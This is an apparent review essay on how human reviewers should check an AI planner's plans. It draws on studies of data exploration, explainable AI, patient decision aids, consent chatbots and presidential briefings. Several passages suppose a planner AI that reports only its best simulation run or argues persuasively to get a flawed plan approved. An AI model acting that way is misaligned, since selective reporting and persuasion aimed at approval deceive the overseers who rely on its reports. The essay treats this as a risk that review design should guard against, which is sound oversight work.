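| Run one test and accept its verdict | 5% | 20% |
| Reject the plan if any of five tests fails | 23% | 0.03% |
| Approve the plan if any of five tests passes | Almost none | 67% |

A reviewer who changes the assumptions after each bad result and stops at the first good one is in effect following the last rule, though nobody would adopt it openly. The reviewer may have a sensible reason for every change. Someone who reads only the final result can't tell that four others came before it.

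False alarms are also easier to correct than false reassurances, because somebody can check the suspected danger against the plan. A false reassurance tends to end the review, so nobody checks it.

### Where the comparison with data analysis stops

Pu and Kay distinguish between tasks that generalise from a sample and tasks that only retrieve information, such as searching for a house to buy. Checking whether step 23 of a plan comes before step 31 is retrieval. A reviewer can check the order of all 780 pairs of steps without correcting for multiple comparisons, because the plan is complete and contains no sampling error. Drill-down is therefore mostly safe from false findings, but questions about how often file copies fail are not, because answering them means generalising from a sample.

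A simulation without random inputs also has no sampling error, because the same settings always produce the same result. Suppose a reviewer assumes that 2% of files are corrupted, and the simulation shows lost records. The reviewer tries 1%, then 0.1%, then a faster network, until no records are lost. Each result may be correct for its settings, but it would be a mistake to treat the last one as a description of the coming weekend, because the reviewer chose its settings to get a good result.

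Choosing the best of many simulated plans can produce a false finding even if the simulator has no randomness, because its estimates can still be wrong. Suppose a planner proposes 20 schedules that would all take ten hours, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by about an hour in either direction. If the errors are independent, the schedule that looks fastest will seem to take about 8.1 hours. Running the simulator again will give the same estimate, so the reviewer would need a rehearsal or a model built by someone else to expose the error.

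### Stating expectations first

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to what they expect before they see the evidence. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, asked 80 people about 16 possible relationships, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have less free time. Half first drew the trend they expected. Everyone then saw a graph of sample data, which was sometimes misleading, and described what they thought the true relationship was.

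People who had drawn their expectations were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who had not. Their false discovery rate was 47%, compared with 54%, and they took no longer overall. In a second experiment, all 120 people drew their expectations. Highlighting the points that contradicted those expectations or showing the uncertainty of the sample made no reliable difference.

The benefit may not carry over to plans. The researchers set the true relationships to match what most people believed, so participants could do well by trusting common sense. But the hospital's staff may all believe that the cancelled nightly backup is still running, and writing that belief down would only strengthen it. The experiment showed signs of this, as people who had drawn a trend were less willing to trust large samples, and one decided that a sample must be wrong because it didn't match their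 drawing.

*Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) compared people's conclusions with those of statistical models given the same graphs. People often did better than the models when the sample was extreme, apparently because they discounted it, but overall they were less accurate and were overconfident. The study again used common belief to determine what counted as true.

A reviewer could instead commit to a test in advance, much as scientists preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Before opening the simulator, the reviewer might write down that the plan must lose no records when 0.1%, 1% or 2% of files are corrupted. The reviewer doesn't have to predict the result correctly, and having written down the test makes it harder to drop the 2% case if the plan fails it.

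### Correction, fresh data and logs

Statistical correction requires stronger evidence from each look at the data as the number of looks grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of looks, so with a total of 5%, each of 20 looks gets 0.25%. *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) adapts this to explorations of unknown length by halving the permitted rate at every new view. With a total of 10%, the first view gets 5%, the second 2.5%, and the tenth about 0.01%. An analyst who knows the subject well enough to ask only a few well-chosen questions therefore needs less evidence for each.

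Applying this stricter standard to alarms would be a bad policy for plan review, because a reviewer who noticed a real danger on the tenth look would have to ignore it unless the evidence was overwhelming. It makes more sense to apply the standard to evidence of safety and to investigate every alarm that is easy to check.

Testing a finding on fresh data avoids the need to count the looks that led to it. The hospital could search half of its old logs for signs of trouble and test what it found on the other half, though a rare fault would be harder to detect in either half. Savvides and colleagues note that this works only if the data can be divided into independent parts, which may not be possible for measurements over time or data about networks. The plan itself can't be divided, but the hospital could get a similar check by rehearsing it with records that nobody used while adjusting it.

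Logging every query would let a hospital see how a reviewer reached a conclusion. Chart exploration is difficult to log this way because software can record which chart was open but not which comparison the person made mentally. Zgraggen and colleagues needed eye-tracking and long interviews to reconstruct those comparisons. Simulations are easier to log because each run has definite inputs and a result. The approval form could then show that the plan lost no records in 3 of the 40 settings tried, and list the other 37.

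The planner should keep the same log, because a static summary can also contain a selected result. If the planner ran 40 simulations and printed only the best one, the reader would see one reassuring number and could not know about the other 39. An automated search can make far more comparisons than a person. Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues, in *Towards Sustainable Insights*, warn that tools that automatically suggest charts and correlations greatly increase the risk of false discoveries. In their own survey, for example, they found that people who go to saunas are more likely to know that the database researcher Mike Stonebraker is not a character in *The Simpsons*.

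## Interactive and static explanations of AI predictions

Many AI systems make a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and a person decides whether to act on it. Researchers in explainable AI have compared fixed and interactive explanations of such predictions more directly than anyone has for plans.

A static explanation, such as a chart of the facts that counted most against a loan applicant, is the same for every user. A manipulable explanation lets the user change something and see the new result, for example by raising the applicant's income to find out whether the AI would then approve the loan. With a conversational explanation, the user asks questions and the system replies in words. Many products use a dashboard, a screen with several charts and controls. The user opens these at will, so a dashboard is interactive too, even though nobody types a question.

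An explanation of a prediction usually describes why the AI gave its answer, and the user still has to judge whether the answer is right. Opening the steps of a plan can show the reviewer the fault itself, such as the order of steps 23 and 31 in the hospital's plan. These experiments therefore apply most to a reviewer who asks the planner for its reasons, and less to one who reads the steps.

They also raise a problem psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something complicated works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who described it in 2002, found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them step by step. A reviewer might likewise feel sure they understand how the hospital's plan protects the records until somebody asks where the last good copy is after step 23.

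### Explanations that people can manipulate

Early results were mixed on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. Kölmel and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Cheng and colleagues explained an algorithm that assessed student applications. People who could adjust the explanation with sliders scored higher on a test of understanding than people with a static version, and reported understanding the algorithm better, but they took longer. In 2022, Bove and colleagues let people sort and display the factors behind an insurance decision, which made them more satisfied but didn't improve their understanding of the decision.

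Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied people's decisions as well as their understanding. With an AI's help, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some could change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. This didn't make their judgments more accurate, but in the reoffending tasks they were more likely to find the AI's help useful.

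An exploratory follow-up suggests why the tool didn't help. People with the interactive version were more likely to fixate on a defendant's age and race and less likely to identify the factors that mattered most statistically. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tool reinforced existing biases.

Kölmel and colleagues held the content equal in their own experiment. They recruited 64 students with technical majors and gave them invented data with variables labelled only A to F, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the world. A, B and C affected the outcome, F. D and E were related to each other but irrelevant to F. For 30 minutes, participants could open any of ten cases and press a button to see ten small changes that would flip the AI's prediction.

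The three groups differed in who controlled the settings behind those examples. In one group, the settings never changed; in another, the computer picked at random which factors to favour or leave out; and in the third, participants chose with sliders.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
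| Felt understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but they found the task harder and more frustrating and did no better on the test. They also left out factors about a third of the time. Kölmel and colleagues think these participants were trying to simplify the task, and that learning to use the sliders distracted them from the data.

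These results don't show that questioning is useless, because every group could choose cases and request new examples as often as it liked. Even the people with fixed settings had more freedom than the reader of a static summary. The experiment is like comparing two reviewers who can both open any step of a plan and rerun its simulation, but only one of whom can change the simulation's assumptions.

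The test scores are also too uncertain to rule out a benefit from control. With about 21 people in each group, the scores are compatible with the sliders raising the average by as much as 0.6 points or lowering it by as much as 1.2. The task was simple, and most people did well without sliders. Participants had no reason to suspect factor C more than factor D, and Kölmel and colleagues point out that sliders may be more useful to someone with a suspicion to test.

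### Conversation compared with reading

The best evidence for follow-up questions comes from an experiment in which a person answered them. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question*, asked 120 people to choose the most accurate of three image-recognition systems. All three gave the same answers for five pictures and differed only in their explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture the system had relied on. A good system might highlight a cat's head and body, while a worse one might also highlight the background.

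Half the participants then discussed the explanations online with what they believed was an AI, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then chose again. The researchers tested two highlighting methods, one much harder to interpret than the other.

| Correct choices | Before conversation | After conversation | Before rereading | After rereading |
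|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder method | 38% | 53% | 37% | 40% |
| Easier method | 82% | 92% | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would give 33%, so people with the harder method had understood almost nothing at first. But before the conversation or the rereading, they rated their understanding about as highly as people with the easier method did.

Both groups spent the same time, so the benefit didn't come from extra study time. But only one group received the expert's answers, so the groups didn't have the same information. Many of the 397 questions that participants asked were about the basics of machine learning or how the highlighting worked, and a page on those subjects might have helped the readers too. The expert was also honest and well informed, and a reviewer can't assume the same of a planner.

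In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared conversational and static explanations of an AI's predictions. In this preliminary study, 42 people predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, with help from an AI. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All participants could see charts of how each factor affected the AI's predictions.

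One group could also question a language model that had access to the prediction model, while the other could read fixed answers based partly on questions people had often asked in an earlier trial. Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made new predictions without either kind of help and answered questions about the model.

| Result | Conversation | Written answers | Baseline |
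|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 (the AI alone) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups beat the AI, and no difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this much, but with only 42 participants, the results are quite uncertain. On the questions about how the model works, the data are compatible with conversation being anywhere from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 15 points better than written answers.

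Participants also made little use of the help, so the study is better evidence about the effect of offering people a chatbot than about the effect of questioning it thoroughly. The study had no group without help, so both groups may have beaten the AI because they had practised with feedback, or because they already knew that few people cycle in very strong winds.

A small healthcare study from October 2026 suggests that conversation may be better than a dashboard at leading people to the right information. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had people with healthcare backgrounds use both a chat assistant and a dashboard to examine an AI that predicts heart disease. Both tools used the same model and explanation methods. The researchers recruited ten people but discarded five sets of answers that showed signs of AI assistance or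 other bad-faith participation, so the results are only suggestive.

With each tool, participants had to find the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five got it right with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important factor across all patients, because the screen showed the chart for all patients beside the one for the individual. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by reading a planner's overall success rate as the chance that a particular plan will work.

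Participants generally found the chat assistant easier to use than the dashboard and its explanations clearer, but they didn't trust it more. All three people the researchers interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two. One reason to keep the dashboard is that a chatbot can hide which model made the predictions. When asked, one participant named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat. A simple decision tree had made the predictions, and Gemini only worked out which information the user wanted.

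Gemini only selected which function to run, and ordinary software displayed the output in a fixed format. Gemini never received the results, so it couldn't misreport them. A hospital could build its review tool the same way, so that a question about deletions brings up the plan's actual steps rather than the planner's description of them.

The language model can still choose the wrong function. In a separate test, the study's version of Gemini responded correctly to 87% of 343 requests, but to only 2 of the 15 that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. When a request didn't specify a patient, some other models picked patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. If the hospital's plan contained several deletions, a reviewer who asked about "the deletion" might see a harmless one and never learn about step 23.

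### When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

Better access to explanations doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. Participants decided on each application alone, then decided again after seeing a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including a what-if tool. Three other groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat assistant. In the basic version, users clicked on ready-made questions. The second version also prompted them to compare the AI's reasons with the reasons they had given for their first decision. In the third, they could type anything to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

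| Group | Final accuracy | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to a right answer when the AI was right | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 |
| Chat with ready-made questions | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 |
| Chat with prompts to compare reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 |

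The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People given explanations became more willing to follow the AI, which sometimes corrected a wrong answer and sometimes led them to abandon a right one. The GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the group with no explanation and was about equally accurate. Some of that time was required, because users of the chat assistants had to view at least two explanations for each application.

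The second column of percentages matters most for plan review. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people kept a right answer 57% of the time without an explanation and 11% of the time after chatting with GPT-4. These figures are rough because each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, but every group with explanations did significantly worse than the group without, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

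He and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for conversation over a dashboard in either understanding or trust, although they write in their abstract that conversation can improve both more than a dashboard does. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions. The prompts to compare reasons, which were meant to make people think more critically, didn't help significantly either.

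He et al. suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance, partly because people who felt they understood the AI better also overrelied on it more often. Kölmel et al. suggest that the same illusion explains a nearly opposite pattern, in which people with the least control over the explanations felt they understood the most.

Neither experiment tested for the illusion directly. Kölmel's participants with fixed settings rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 7 and scored 7.7 out of 10, which isn't obviously overconfident. The participants with sliders may have underestimated themselves. A better test would ask participants how many questions they expected to get right and compare that with their scores. The hospital could do something similar by asking reviewers to write down, without looking at the plan, where a good copy of the records exists at each stage.

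All of the participants who received explanations in He's experiment could choose what to look at, so it can't show whether a fixed explanation would have been safer. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems, suggests that fixed explanations might not be safer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. According to UMass, 72 of the evaluators were experts, the proposals came from a 2024 competition on health equity, and the advice came from GPT-4.

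Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also read a written rationale for it. People with AI advice were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales made people follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues found that people followed the advice more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria for judging a proposal.

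Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In the 2025 version, people made better decisions with either kind of advice than alone. In the newer version, rationales also led evaluators to reject many more proposals that should have gone forward. The researchers think that people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal, and so overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

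"Better" here means closer to the verdict of a panel of four human experts, as Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* notes. Nobody yet knows which proposals will succeed, and an unusual idea the panel liked could still fail. The pattern also appears outside this competition. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of a May 2026 paper, Laura Marusich and colleagues found that written explanations from a language model made people rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong, without making their decisions more accurate.

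A planner that acts to get its plan approved would argue for it, so the extra mistakes would probably be approvals of bad plans rather than rejections of good ones. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the summary describe steps in the plan instead of giving reasons to approve it. A reviewer who is convinced by a rationale such as "The move is safe because the software detects copying errors" may stop there. A description such as "Step 23 deletes the old backups, and step 31 tests the new copy" is about as long, but it leaves the reviewer to judge whether that order is acceptable.

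## Interactive and static decision aids for patients

Medical researchers have compared interactive and static material with far more people than AI researchers have. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that helps someone choose between medical options, such as two treatments for the same cancer. According to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), an aid should at least make the decision explicit, give evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them. Patients have to judge options that an expert has drawn up, much as a reviewer has to judge an AI's plan.

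Patient decision aids are only partly comparable to summaries of an AI's plan. Many medical decisions have no single right answer, so most trials measure what patients know rather than whether they chose correctly. Also, people who write decision aids usually want patients to make up their own minds, while an AI planner may try to get its plan approved.

The 2024 review pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 compared with usual care, and made people nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. But usual care meant general information or nothing, so these trials can't show whether an interactive aid is better than a printed one. Testing that requires a trial that gives both groups the same content, one in an interactive aid and the other in a printed one.

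### The DATES trial

Jimbo, Kelly-Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Decision Aid to Technologically Enhance Shared decision making (DATES)*, set out the plan for such a trial. Patients in Michigan who were due for colorectal cancer screening came to their clinic an hour early and used a website on a laptop. Everyone could read the same information about the available tests, which were mainly colonoscopy and a stool blood test. Half the patients also had two interactive tools:

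- The first asked about their own and their family's health, then told them whether their risk was average, increased or unknown.
- The second asked them to pick the three features of a test that mattered most to them, such as accuracy or discomfort, and named the test that fitted best.

Patients in both groups took a printed summary page to their doctor, who couldn't tell from it which version they had used. Six months later, the researchers checked medical records to see who had been screened.

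In 2019, Jimbo, Sen and colleagues reported in *Interactivity in a Decision Aid* that 36.1% of the 284 patients with the interactive tools had been screened, compared with 40.5% of the 286 without them (p = 0.29). Given these rates, the tools might have lowered screening by as much as 12 percentage points or raised it by as much as 4. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a rise of 15 points, which these results make very unlikely. Knowledge and the intention to get screened rose in both groups, and the increases did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the tools weren't worth the resources needed to build and maintain them.

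By contrast, in a small earlier pilot by the same team, 42% of patients given a previous version of the interactive aid were screened, compared with 20% of those given a non-interactive website.

Both groups in the main trial had higher screening rates than 440 patients who received usual care, of whom 18.6% were screened. The usual-care patients were eligible for the study but had not taken part, so this comparison was not randomized. People who will come in an hour early for a study may already be more willing to be screened, which probably explains some of the gap.

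Both groups in the trial received nearly the same information, but the interactive group received slightly more because they also learned their own risk category. The trial is weaker evidence about follow-up questions, because patients answered the website's questions rather than asking their own. The hospital's equivalent would be a form where a reviewer enters what matters most about the move and then gets a recommendation for one of two schedules.

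Trials on prostate cancer screening had similar results. Baptista, Teles Sampaio and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids*, reviewed seven trials with 4,714 men. In the largest, 631 men used a website with interactive features and 630 read a printed aid with the same basic content. Across the trials that compared the two formats, the groups did not differ in knowledge, uncertainty about the decision, or how many men had the test.

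In two smaller trials, men who used a website scored about half a standard deviation lower on knowledge afterwards than men who watched a video. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) This may be because a video plays to the end, while website visitors can skip pages. Someone who reviews an AI's plan by choosing which steps to open could likewise miss some of them.

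### Filling in a graph by hand

Some designers hope people will absorb a number better if they have to do something with it. *Cool but Counterproductive* (Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman, 2011) tested this online with more than 3,300 adults, who imagined they had thyroid cancer and had to choose between two equally effective treatments. In one version, the first treatment caused fatigue in 12% of patients and mouth or throat problems in 21%. The second caused fatigue in 11% and mouth or throat problems in 15%, so it was clearly better.

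Half the participants saw each risk as a grid of 100 blocks with the right number coloured in. The others saw the same percentages beside blank grids and had to colour in the blocks themselves.

| Result | Viewed the graphs | Filled in the graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Left the survey at the graphs | 3% | 23% |
| Median time on the graphs, among those who stayed | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Chose the clearly better treatment, among those who answered | 73.8% | 61.6% |
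| Chose it, among everyone who started | 64.0% | 41.9% |

The first two rows cover all versions of the scenario, and the last two cover only the version with a clearly better treatment. When one treatment was only slightly better, the two groups chose about equally well.

Even the 243 people who filled in all four graphs correctly did no better than those who just looked at graphs. Of the 243, 67.5% chose the better treatment, compared with 73.8% of those who just looked, so mistakes in using the tool don't explain the result. These 243 were probably more careful than average, so the task may have done more harm than the comparison suggests. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues think the task distracted people from the meaning of the numbers. Someone can colour in 21 blocks and then 15 without comparing the two numbers.

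The experiment used only one interface, which nobody outside the team had tested for ease of use, and real patients would presumably try harder than people answering a survey. It also tested manipulation rather than questioning, since participants could learn nothing from the graph that wasn't already on the page. Many of them disliked the task enough to give up, unlike the factory managers who wrongly believed that their what-if tool helped.

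In a second experiment, reported in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) showed 4,198 people one of ten displays. In some, the coloured blocks appeared one at a time or settled into a group. In two, people had to press a button that shuffled the blocks, which was meant to convey that side effects occur at random. No animated display led to better choices or knowledge than a still picture with the coloured blocks grouped together, and most did worse on at least one measure.

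According to the 2011 paper, two earlier studies had more encouraging results. Natter and Berry found that people who drew a bar graph of a medicine's side effects in a paper booklet understood the risk more accurately than people who only looked at a bar graph. The 2011 paper suggests that bar graphs may have worked better because they are more familiar than grids of blocks, and that working on paper may also have helped.

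Ancker and colleagues had people click on squares in a grid until they uncovered one that stood for a person who fell ill. This narrowed the gap in perceived risk between people who were good with numbers and people who were bad with them.

In Ancker's task, people get a feel for how rare an event is by clicking squares until they find an affected one. If 2 squares in 100 are affected, this takes about 34 random clicks on average. If 20 are affected, it takes about 5. Hogarth and Soyer's participants got a similar feel for probability by watching random outcomes. Colouring in blocks to match a printed number doesn't give people this experience. This suggests giving reviewers of a plan controls that reveal something new, such as what is left on each disk after a given step, rather than exercises that repeat the summary.

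### Optional detail, clearer evidence and tailoring

Syrowatka, Krömker and colleagues (2016), in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, found 18 randomized trials that measured patients' knowledge. On average, patients who used a computer-based aid scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who received usual care or another aid. To look for useful features, the researchers then compared aids with a given feature to aids without it.

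| Feature | Average gain in knowledge with it | Average gain without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient controls access to information | 0.59 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Information tailored to the patient | 0.40 | 0.71 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Stories about other patients | 0.43 | 0.65 | No |

"Control" here covers several features. Aids improved patients' knowledge more when they offered optional detail, such as "learn more" sections (p = 0.05), or had features that made the evidence clearer, such as glossaries and summaries (p = 0.03). Menus and search functions made no reliable difference.

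Optional detail is a form of drill-down, so this result is some of the more favorable evidence for interactive review. But each trial compared a whole aid with something else rather than randomly assigning individual features, and 23 of the 58 studies in the wider review tested aids that combined five or all six of the main types of feature. Half of the 58 compared the aid with another aid, and it is harder to show a gain over another aid than over usual care. If tailored aids were more often compared with other aids, they would show smaller gains even if tailoring helped.

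Syrowatka and colleagues also made more than 30 comparisons of this kind, so one or two could look significant by chance. They describe their results as preliminary and call for experiments that test one feature at a time.

Evidence can be made clearer without a computer. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a stool blood test for colorectal cancer. In the example, 0.3% of people have the cancer, and the test is positive for 50% of those who have it and 3% of those who don't. Few readers could tell from these percentages how worried someone with a positive result should be.

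The same facts are much easier to use as counts. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of those test positive. Another 300 test positive without having it, so 15 of the 315 people who test positive, about 5%, have cancer. A planner's summary could also report the reliability of its copying checks as counts, which would help every reviewer without requiring them to ask questions.

### Talking to someone before giving consent

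Research on informed consent tests follow-up questions more fairly. People have to understand a medical study's purpose and risks before joining it, but they often don't. Researchers have tried to help them with better forms, videos, computer programs, and longer conversations.

In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed this work and concluded that more one-on-one time with a member of the study team or a neutral educator seemed to be the most effective method. *Study needed on consent process*, a trade-press article about the review, gives the number of trials in which each method worked. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013), Nishimura, Carey and colleagues repeated the review with more trials, many of which Flory and Emanuel had also included. The last column of the table shows the median change across the trials for which Nishimura and colleagues list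 scores.

| Method | Trials with a significant gain, 2004 | Trials with a significant gain, 2013 | Median change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer discussion with a person | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | +10.5 points |
| Better consent form | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | +3 points |
| Video or computer program | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | +4 points |
| Quiz with corrections | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +11 points |

Discussion looks better than a rewritten form here, but the 2013 review's pooled results show a larger average gain from better forms (1.73 standard deviations) than from discussion (0.53 in the abstract, 1.03 in the main text). The figure for forms comes from only 11 of the 22 trials, whose results varied enormously. Forms also helped much more when people were imagining a decision about joining a study (2.23) than when they were really deciding (0.57). The figure for discussion comes from only four trials,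 so it's unclear which method is better.

"Discussion" took very different forms in the individual trials. In one, 230 cancer patients received the usual explanation, and some also spoke by telephone with an oncology nurse. Those who did scored 83% on a test of understanding, compared with 66% for the rest. In another, of 113 people with HIV, those who had an extra conversation with the doctor enrolling them scored 63%, compared with 60% for those who did not. In India, a group session with a nurse worked no better than individual counselling.

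Almost all of these conversations gave people extra time and explanation as well as a chance to ask questions. Some were standardized, and the staff member may have done most of the talking. According to the trade-press article, the discussions in the 2004 review ranged from a 30-minute call to several sessions of up to two hours.

### Chatbots that answer patients' questions

Since 2023, a few trials have put a language model in the nurse's place. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, describe three that used ChatGPT:

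- In Turkey, heart patients either had a doctor explain coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, or put their questions to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group understood the risks significantly better, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.
- In Canada, some men talked to ChatGPT before an appointment about a vasectomy. Their doctors rated their understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for other patients, and the appointments took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.
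- In China, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious after consent with ChatGPT's help than after the usual process, and more satisfied with what they had been taught.

Only the first of these results is about patients' own understanding of the risks. The Canadian doctors gave their impression of how much patients knew. Lower anxiety would be a good sign only if the patients had been too anxious before, and false reassurance would lower it too. None of the three results shows whether patients made better decisions. Patients in all three trials also knew whether they had used ChatGPT. The review describes no group that read a fixed set of good answers, so the chatbot may have helped because it answered each patient's own questions, or simply because it gave them more information than a busy doctor could.

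A study of spinal surgery suggests that patients who rely on asking questions may miss information in a standard consent form. Stroop and colleagues put 139 questions to ChatGPT and compared its answers with such a form. The answers covered only 48% of the form's content, though they added 22% that was new. Surgeons found nearly all of the answers easy to understand, but 31% were too general and 1.3% contained serious medical errors. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but even a perfect model might leave out a risk that the form lists for every patient if nobody asks about it.

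Answers can also be wrong when a model adds to its source. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which GPT-4 summarized consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of readers reported understanding the trial better, but the model made errors when it went beyond the original text.

Shortening a text can also make it worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, another 2026 review, describes a Korean study in which a language model made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers rated the new version's description of the risks lower than the original's.

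### Answers, time or being tested

Extra answers, extra time and a test of understanding could each explain why conversations help. Consent trials can't separate the effects of answers and time, because people who got more answers nearly always got more time too. The best evidence that answers help by themselves is still Zhang, Yang and Li's image-recognition experiment, which gave both groups equal time, though not equal information.

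The effect of testing patients is easier to isolate. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals used the same computer-based consent process before surgery. Doctors asked half of them to repeat in their own words what they had just heard. Those patients scored 71.4% on a test of understanding, compared with 68.2% for the others (p = 0.03), and the process took 2.6 minutes longer. The difference was largest among patients having neck artery surgery, who scored 73.4% with repeat back and 67.7% without it.

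The gain is small but took little effort, and patients didn't have to think of any questions. Testing probably isn't the only cause, because a doctor who hears a mistake can correct it, which adds some explanation.

Some larger gains from testing are less trustworthy. In all five successful quiz trials in the 2004 review, patients practised on the exact wording of the final test. Flory and Emanuel regarded this as a serious flaw, since patients could have improved by memorizing the answers. A hospital that tests its reviewers should therefore vary the questions from plan to plan and have someone other than the planner mark the answers, in case the planner is wrong about its own plan.

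## Oral briefings and written intelligence reports for leaders

National leaders often face the same kind of problem as someone reviewing an AI's plan. They have to decide how much to believe intelligence agencies that know far more than they do, after reading a few pages, asking some questions, or both. The best-documented example is the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a secret summary of world events and threats that intelligence agencies prepare for the US president.

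Nobody has randomly assigned presidents to read or listen to briefings, as researchers did with patients, so most of the evidence comes from case histories. These overrepresent failures, because disasters lead to inquiries and memoirs, but usually nobody records a question that clears up a misunderstanding. The cases can therefore show how reading or questioning went wrong, but not how often, or which works better.

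### How the brief works

According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, each President's Daily Brief (PDB) in 2001 had six to eight short articles on subjects that CIA staff had chosen. In The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, Beth Sanner, who briefed Trump, compares the PDB to a classified newsletter. Briefers take it to a couple of dozen senior officials, but analysts write it with the president in mind.

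Officials often ask the briefer follow-up questions. Intelligence agencies typically send out the answers in the same format as the brief, according to the WMD Commission's 2005 report on why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The system therefore combines a fixed summary with interactive questioning, though some answers arrive only in a later document.

Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President*, a history published by the CIA, traces secret briefings for presidential candidates to 1952, when Harry Truman had the agency brief both candidates. According to the CIA's *President's Daily Brief*, John F. Kennedy received a daily written "Checklist", which the PDB replaced in December 1964.

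Presidents have used the brief very differently. Most go over it alone, and Lyndon Johnson read it at bedtime, according to WGBH's *The CIA's Morning Briefing* (2018). The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* quotes a memo to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's adviser, that mentions a "widely shared suspicion" that Nixon did not read it at all.

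In CNN's *Interview With Bob Woodward* (2004), the journalist said that Bill Clinton preferred written reports, while George W. Bush insisted that the CIA director brief him in person, which took 20 to 30 minutes almost every morning. BTPM (2021), citing Helgerson's book, reported that Trump had two 45-minute briefings a week late in his first term and none in its last few weeks.

### What each form is good for

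Agencies learn from a leader's questions what the leader wants to know, and a briefer who hears those questions can notice and correct a misunderstanding. With a written report, many analysts can check the wording, agencies that disagree can record their dissent, and every reader gets the same words, which investigators can still read years later.

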